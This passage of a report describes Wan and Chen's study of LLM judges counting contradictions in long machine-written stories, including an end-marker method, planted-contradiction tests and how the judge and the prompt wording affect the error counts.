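The density of subtypes fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000. These drops exaggerate the problem because repeated errors of one subtype count only once. The density of individual contradictions fell less, by 26% and then 31%. If it had stayed at its 20,000-word level, the judge would have reported about 18 contradictions in each of the longest stories, twice as many as it did.

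Wan and Chen argue that a judge can't list every contradiction in a text this long, though the longer stories might also have been more consistent. They cite *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-judge for Long-form Output Evaluation*, a 2026 benchmark by Junjie Chen and colleagues, as evidence that judges find less in very long inputs. GPT-4o's results on the joined ContraDoc documents fit this explanation, and suggest that a weaker model can miss errors even when there are only two in 76 sentences.

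A short list of errors from one reading is poor evidence that a long report is sound. Correcting those errors and running the check again may reveal more, as deleting sentences did in ContraDoc.

### Checking the ending against everything before it

Wan and Chen address this by limiting the claims that the judge examines without limiting the evidence. They insert a marker near the end of the story and instruct the judge to report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after it. Everything before the marker still counts as evidence. In a story of 100,000 words and 40 chapters, the marker comes before the last four chapters, so the judge looks for errors in roughly 10,000 words. The exception is abandoned plot elements, which the judge has to look for in the whole story.

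This resembles a sliding window, but it doesn't hide the distant passage that a claim contradicts. It also largely removed the decline. In stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote from a rolling summary, the judge reported 10.9 contradictions per 10,000 words at 20,000 words, 11.5 at 50,000 and 11.8 at 100,000. The figures for NSTAgent were 8.4, 8.9 and 7.2, so some decline may remain at 100,000 words.

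A program could check a complete text in stretches of 10,000 words, marking each stretch in turn and giving the judge everything up to the end of it. For a 20,000-word report, the judge would read 30,000 words over two readings, 1.5 times as much as in a single reading. A 100,000-word novel would take ten readings and 550,000 words, or 5.5 times as much. Wan and Chen score only the endings, so the benefit of checking a whole text this way is untested.

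The method works only if the judge can still connect the ending with facts from much earlier. To test this, Wan and Chen planted 120 pairs of contradictory statements in NSTAgent's stories, one pair per story. The later statement was in the marked ending, and the earlier one was just before the marker, halfway through the preceding text, or in the opening chapter. The statements were up to about 101,000 words apart.

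DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported all 120 pairs and put 119 in the right category. Neither the length of the story nor the distance between the statements made a measurable difference. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge found 93% of the contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000 words.

This result doesn't conflict with the declining density in whole stories. The planted pairs test whether a judge can connect two distant statements, while scoring a whole story also tests whether it can list everything wrong. A judge could connect any one obvious pair and still report only half of the roughly 18 contradictions in a long story.

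The planted statements were also unusually easy to notice. In 24 other stories, the researchers inserted pairs of statements that agreed with each other, and the judge reported an error in 79% of them, mostly because the inserted text didn't match the story's style. Its reporting of all 120 contradictory pairs is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The judge named the exact type of contradiction in 117 of those 120 pairs but reported the corresponding type in only 25% of the harmless ones, which is a fairer comparison. Distance didn't stop the judge from finding these explicit contradictions, but a subtle conflict, such as the one between the canteen lunches and the employees who work from home, could be much harder to find.

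### How the judge affects the count

The number of errors found in a text depends on the judge and the counting rule. In ConStory-Bench, where o4-mini was the judge, densities ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 errors per 10,000 words. Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found 4.5 to 9.6 by the same counting rule in stories of about 10,000 words. When they counted every contradiction separately, the range was 6.4 to 16.8.

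Different writing models account for some of this, but DOME, the system that writes with a knowledge graph, appears in both studies. Its density was 1.0 in ConStory-Bench. Wan and Chen used the same counting rule and found 9.6 when DOME used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 6.9 when it used GPT-5.6 Luna, though the stories differed between the two studies.

Missed errors alone can't explain a seven- to ninefold difference. If ConStory-Checker found 55% of DOME's errors, the same share it found of the planted ones, the true density would be at most 1.9. The rest must come from differences in the stories, false alarms, or what each judge treats as a contradiction.

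Small changes to the instructions can also have large effects. In Wan and Chen's trial, just marking every chapter for checking nearly tripled the number of reports. In the run without these marks, the judge was told to report only errors that came after a marker, but there was no marker. It still reported some errors. The researchers reviewed all the reports by hand and found that, of the errors confirmed from either run, the judge had reported about 38% without the marks and 91% with them. The output of the faulty run would not have revealed that most of these errors were missing.

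Comparisons between writing methods are more stable than the counts. For each of the two writing models, Wan and Chen got the same ranking of their five methods whether they counted subtypes or individual contradictions. They did not score the same stories with a second judge, so the ranking might still depend on using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge.
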